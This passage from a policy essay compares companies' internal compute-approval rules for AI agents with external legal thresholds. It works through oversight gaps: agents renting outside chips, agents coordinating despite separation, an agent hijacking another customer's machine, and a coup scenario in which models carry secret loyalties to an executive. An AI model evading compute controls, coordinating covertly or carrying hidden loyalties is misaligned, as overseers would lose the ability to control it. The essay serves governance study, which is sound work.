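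Using the method on a data centre would be much harder. Kimpson tested one chip and one model of 168 million parameters, and didn't include the disguise that had worked best against the earlier classifiers. A company that serves dozens of models would have to record each of them. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each chip, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. Inspectors could look for alarms on many chips at the same time, since a large training run needs thousands of chips at once.

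An alarm also shows only that a chip did something its operator hadn't declared. The chip might have been training a model, running a weather simulation or serving a new product that nobody had recorded yet. The sensor doesn't count FLOP, so inspectors would still have to add up the chips and hours to tell whether the work could have come near a legal threshold.

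## How internal and external compute governance compare

Treaty inspectors would have to find a few very large training runs among millions of chips that belong to other people. A company that makes its agents ask permission handles requests for much smaller amounts of compute, many times a day, on machines it controls. The table compares existing external rules with an internal rule that uses the 1,000 GPU-hour threshold from the earlier examples.

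| | Internal approval requirement | External rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The company's agents, and its staff if the company says so | Companies, including their leaders, and sellers of chips |
| Who decides | A reviewer the company appoints | Lawmakers and regulators. Officials license some chip exports, but nobody licenses training runs |
| What they measure | Compute per job, agent or task, for training and for running models | Mostly the total FLOP used to train one model |
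| Typical size | 1,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP |
| Timing | Before a job starts | Notice around the time a run passes the threshold, then reports at release, at intervals or after an incident |
| Information available | Code, data, logs and the agent's own records | The company's estimates, summaries and incident reports |
| Enforcement | The scheduler holds the job | Fines, limits on sales, refused export licences |
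| Incentive to relax | Approvals delay the company's own research | Governments fear falling behind other countries |

For jobs between the internal threshold and the legal ones, the company's own rule is usually the only limit. This division of labour makes sense because a regulator can monitor tens of models but not a million jobs a week.

A company's incentive to relax its rule grows as its agents improve. Pistillo and colleagues point out that once agents do most of the research, the steps that people still perform limit its speed, so each step the company removes speeds up the work more than the one before. Suppose a research cycle takes one day of agents' work and four approvals of a day each. Removing one approval shortens the cycle from five days to four, which makes research 25% faster, while removing the last one shortens it from two days to one, which doubles the speed.

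Competition can also tempt governments to weaken oversight. President Trump signed an order on AI oversight in June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reported. The order lets the federal government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release, but developers can decline. A law usually takes longer to undo than a company policy, but an executive order may not, as the quick end of the 2023 order on training reports showed.

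### A large experiment and a frontier training run

Suppose an agent wants to test a new training method with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the utilisation assumed earlier, this takes about 350,000 GPU-hours, or 2,000 chips for a week, and costs about $870,000 in rent. The job is about 350 times the internal threshold, so the agent has to ask for permission first.

The experiment uses a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk and a two-hundredth of California's. The EU also has a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a language model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and providers of such models have some documentation duties. But those duties begin when the company puts the model on the market, so if the agent records the result and deletes the model, regulators will probably never hear of it.

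A training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for about 58 days and cost nearly $350 million in rent. It exceeds the EU, California and New York thresholds, so the company will have duties in each place where the law is in force and covers it. But if an AI agent tries to start the run, only the company's internal rule can require it to get permission first.

If the company's research leaders plan the run themselves, a rule written for AI agents doesn't apply. Somebody will still have to approve the money, and many people will know about the run. External rules add a record outside the company and duties that its managers can't cancel. Together, the two kinds of rule cover this case better than any other, but it is also the case most likely to be noticed even without them.

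### Agents that don't train anything

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents that write code and analyse results but don't train any models. If they work at the rate estimated for the Navier–Stokes agents, they keep about 600 chips busy. Together, they pass the internal threshold in less than two hours. If the company counts each agent separately, each takes more than five years to reach it.

Even a cumulative budget helps only when agents launch other agents. If staff launch the whole group, as they did for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, no agent requests compute, so the approval requirement is not triggered. The company would need to require staff to get approval too, at least for groups above a certain size.

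External training thresholds don't cover this case, and counting the agents' compute as training would make little difference. In a year, the 30,000 agents would use about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* suggests that lawmakers could set a limit on the total compute a company uses to run a system, and attach duties to exceeding it. A company would find this harder to game than a rule that depends on whether it calls the work "research". The paper acknowledges that such a limit may not track risk directly. For these agents, the limit would also have to be far lower than today's training thresholds.

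### Chips rented from someone else

An agent with internet access and a way to pay could spend $300,000 to rent 500 chips for ten days. That is 120,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The company's scheduler would not record the job, so the internal rule depends on the cloud quotas and network restrictions described earlier.

The cloud provider knows exactly how many chips the customer is using, but existing American law doesn't require it to check whether an AI agent placed the order. The warning system that Egan and Heim propose wouldn't help either. If its first warning came at 7 million GPU-hours, as in the earlier example, this agent would use less than 2% of that.

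So both kinds of rule can miss a rental more than a hundred times the size of the internal threshold. Providers could catch more of these by confirming large new rentals with the company through a separate channel, much as banks check unusual payments. This would work for an account in the company's name, but not if the agent had taken over another customer's machine, as happened during the July attack, because the provider would then contact the wrong customer.

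### A run ordered by the company's leaders

An internal rule doesn't bind people who can waive it. A chief executive can approve a request personally, replace the reviewer, raise the threshold, or tell an engineer to launch the job without a request. Reviewers also work for the company, so objecting means opposing their own employer.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power over a country. It names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try. All of its scenarios need AI much more capable than the systems that existed when the report came out.

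In one scenario, a chief executive replaces employees with AI systems that follow instructions, then has those systems give the next generation of models a secret loyalty to the executive. These models build the same loyalty into their successors, and the military eventually buys some of them, all without any human employee having to know.

An approval requirement could make this harder only if someone other than the executive controlled the approvals. The executive also might not need much compute. If fine-tuning were enough to implant the loyalty, the 42 GPU-hour job in the earlier example would fall below both the internal threshold and every legal one. If the loyalty were instead added during a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, regulators would know about the run, but they couldn't tell from its size what the model had learned.

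Forethought therefore wants security measures that protect against even a company's most senior people. It suggests having several people review all code used in model development, and having separate human teams control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work. It also says that access to models without safeguards could require more than one person's permission. For compute, a company could require two people who report to different executives to approve requests above the threshold, and have the board decide on any change to the threshold.

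The report acknowledges that a determined leader could remove these measures too. It argues that they are still worth having because many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Other powerful people may also resist the removal, especially if the measure imposes little burden and the leader has no good excuse for removing it. These arguments are speculative when applied to coups, but they apply equally well to more ordinary abuses. A chief executive who is falling behind a competitor may want to skip a safety review, but may hesitate if that requires a recorded board vote.

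Laws have the advantage of being harder to remove than company policies, though Forethought notes that they are also harder to establish. But a government can also abuse control over compute. If one agency could approve or forbid every large training run, a head of state who controlled that agency could favour a loyal company and deny compute to the others. Forethought therefore recommends oversight by several bodies, including legislatures and courts, and warns against centralising all advanced AI development in one project.

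### Why outsiders shouldn't approve every job

The danger from leaders is a good reason to want outside checks, but it doesn't mean a regulator should make the company's decisions. A company can lower its threshold on the day it learns of a way to retrain a model with less compute, while the EU's threshold has stayed the same through years of progress. A company can also write much more specific rules, such as one covering any job that loads a monitoring model's weights. Its reviewers can read the code and question the researcher who set the task.

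If a regulator had to approve every AI agent job above 1,000 GPU-hours, one company would send about 250 requests a week and ten companies would send 2,500, using the job sizes assumed in the discussion of thresholds. The regulator would need many experts who could understand unfinished research at ten competing companies. If it fell behind, most of the harmless research would wait along with the dangerous requests.

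Outside control also puts company secrets at risk. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* accepts that companies legitimately worry that disclosed information could reach competitors through leaks, security breaches or public records laws. A trusted intermediary could examine the information instead, but it would need secure premises, qualified staff and strict procedures. Chan and colleagues rate data on how a company uses its compute as highly sensitive, because the data reveals the company's resources and how productively the company turns them into research. In 2024, many leading developers stopped publishing how much compute their largest training runs used.

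Regulators in other industries already see confidential information. In the United States, the nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing a drug on people. Confidentiality is therefore not a sufficient reason to keep outsiders away. These examples are weaker evidence that outsiders could approve each step of AI research, since a reactor's design, unlike AI research, doesn't change every day. It would be better for the company to decide on individual jobs and for outsiders to check that it has a sensible rule and follows it.

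### How far the law reaches inside the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, published in January 2026, examines how laws and bills in the EU and the United States treat AI systems that a company uses only internally. It finds some coverage in both jurisdictions, but also large gaps.

California's SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so developers have to publish a report on a new model only when they release it outside the company. But the law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review those assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company.

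They also have to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The law doesn't define "extensive use", which could mean many users, many hours of work, or heavy reliance on the results. The state doesn't receive the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify the summaries, but employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents have legal protection if they report concerns.

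None of these provisions limits how much compute agents may use. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote its approval requirement into its framework, leaders who ignored it would put the company in breach of the law. They could change the framework, but would have to publish any material change within 30 days. Writing the requirement into the framework is probably the most direct way to give an internal rule some legal force today. The fine is small next to a $350 million training run, so publicity may matter more than the fine.

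New York's law has nearly the same provisions on internal use as California's. It also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, so officials at least know whom to ask. It lacks California's protections for employees and covers only models with some connection to New York.

The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but the paper argues that this exemption shouldn't cover AI that speeds up development of commercial models. The duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market. According to the Act's preamble, a model should also count as placed on the market when the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On that reading, most models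 behind internal agents would have to comply.

This interpretation is untested, and the paper doesn't apply it consistently. It says regulators will mostly receive a general description of safety procedures for internal systems, because the detailed report on a model is due only when the model goes on the market. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due for internal systems too. Companies need the Commission to clarify whether internal use counts.

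Even when a law applies, the company largely decides when a system has changed enough to need a new assessment. A company might assess its agents in January, then fine-tune them and connect them to new tools throughout February. By March the agents might be able to do much more, even though no single change looked important. The EU's code of practice lists access to more tools and greater inference compute as reasons to update a report. But a company could argue that raising its agents' allowance for experiments from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours fits neither reason.

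Federal rules cover less. The voluntary examination under Trump's June order takes place before public release, so a model that stays inside the company may never go through it. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which companies to ask. Its ban on deploying models that don't comply would cover only release outside the company.

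### Permission lists and records of compute

Outsiders can check an internal rule only if they know what it says. Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep a list of what their AI systems may do and how much human review each action needs. The list would cover actions such as starting training runs, changing production code, deploying models and opening sensitive data. For each action, the company would report the normal level of permission and any notable exceptions.

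An entry for compute might specify that agents can start jobs of up to 1,000 GPU-hours per task, need one reviewer's approval for larger jobs, and need two reviewers' approval for any job that changes a monitoring model. Companies already make such decisions when they set up agents, so writing them down should be fairly easy. A detailed list could help an attacker find weak points, but a summary would be less sensitive.

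Chan and colleagues warn that formal permissions may differ from actual practice. A company might grant exceptions easily, or its reviewers might approve requests without reading them. Suppose the list requires approval above 1,000 GPU-hours, and the scheduler shows that agents ran 400 jobs above that limit in a month. If 150 ran under a standing exemption and reviewers approved another 200 within a minute of receiving them, only 50 could have had a proper review. The list would be accurate, but someone who read only the list could wrongly conclude that all 400 jobs were properly reviewed.

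Outsiders therefore need usage records too. Chan and colleagues also propose measuring how a company divides its compute among training, evaluation, experiments, running models internally, and serving customers. The company could use software to sort the jobs on its clusters into these categories. If the compute used to run models internally grows much faster than the compute used to serve customers, agents are probably doing more of the research. Comparing the two helps distinguish such a shift from overall company growth.

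The measure doesn't show who chose the experiments. A 4,100 GPU-hour test counts the same whether a researcher specified every detail or an agent designed and launched it alone. To check an approval requirement, the company would have to separate experiments that a person approved from those that agents started within their allowance. Companies may also define the categories differently, which would make comparisons between companies unreliable.

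Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments because the data is sensitive, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Those totals could show whether agents are gaining control of more compute overall, but not whether one company had stopped enforcing its rule.

### The compute that agents can allocate themselves

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much compute agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, which is a measure much closer to the approval threshold. They would add agents' access to training runs and model evaluations, because agents can use all of these to pursue their own research directions without human authorisation. The measure covers single agents and groups that can coordinate.

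This measure covers all the compute that agents can use without anyone's approval, whether or not they have used it. An agent that may use 1,000 GPU-hours counts as having 1,000 at its discretion, even if it has used only 50 so far. The measure would therefore rise as soon as a company loosened its rule, even if the agents' behaviour hadn't changed yet.

The total compute available to a group of agents depends greatly on whether the allowance applies to each agent or to each task. If 30,000 agents each have an allowance of 1,000 GPU-hours and all of them can coordinate, together they control 30 million GPU-hours. That is about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the same agents work on 2,000 tasks and share one allowance per task, the total is 2 million GPU-hours, or about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that reported only "1,000 GPU-hours" would leave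 out which of these totals applied.

The proposal doesn't specify a unit of compute, the period the limit covers, or how to determine which agents can coordinate. Determining which agents can coordinate is the hardest of these. The agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. A cautious company would treat agents as one group unless it had tested the barriers between them. The company should also state how often the allowance renews, since 1,000 GPU-hours a week is a much looser limit than 1,000 for a whole task.

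Pistillo and colleagues combine this measure with the level of automation, because compute is more dangerous when agents also choose how to use it. In their example, an agent that people have told to make code run faster on AI chips can make only narrow technical choices, while an automated researcher that designs new kinds of models could influence how the company trains and tests its next model. They also ask companies to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task, since a company-wide average such as Anthropic's 26% could hide one.

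Under one proposal, a federal standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, would quickly draft a common reporting format. Companies could then report confidentially to the government or include the figures in the reports that state laws already require. A California agency recommended in November 2026 that the state make companies report levels of automation. Disclosure of discretionary compute is still only a proposal.

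### Evaluators inside the company

Companies would collect nearly all of these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. An outside reviewer can find weaknesses in a company's account. For example, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. But such a review doesn't establish whether the company's records are complete.

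An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access to its systems and staff, could check directly whether the company follows a compute rule. The evaluator could compare the permission list with the scheduler's records to find jobs that ran without approval, and submit a test request that a reviewer ought to refuse. The evaluator should also compare the scheduler's total with the number of chips the company owns and rents, because an unauthorised cluster wouldn't appear in the scheduler's records. The history of changes to the threshold would show whether leaders had waived the rule for their own projects.

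The terms of access determine how useful this is. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies could withdraw at any time for any reason. They could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly mentioned a removal only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. But METR kept control of publication, sending the companies a draft a week in advance as notice without asking for their approval.

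Such terms may have been necessary to get companies to take part, and outsiders learned more from the assessment than they otherwise would have. But these terms are too weak for checking a rule that a company's leaders may want to break, because the leaders could end the assessment when it reached the jobs they wanted to hide. Pistillo and colleagues report growing interest in embedded evaluation among companies and governments, but doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. An evaluator who checks compute would need guaranteed access, for a fixed period, to the scheduler's records and cloud bills, and the right to tell a regulator about a waiver without the company's consent.
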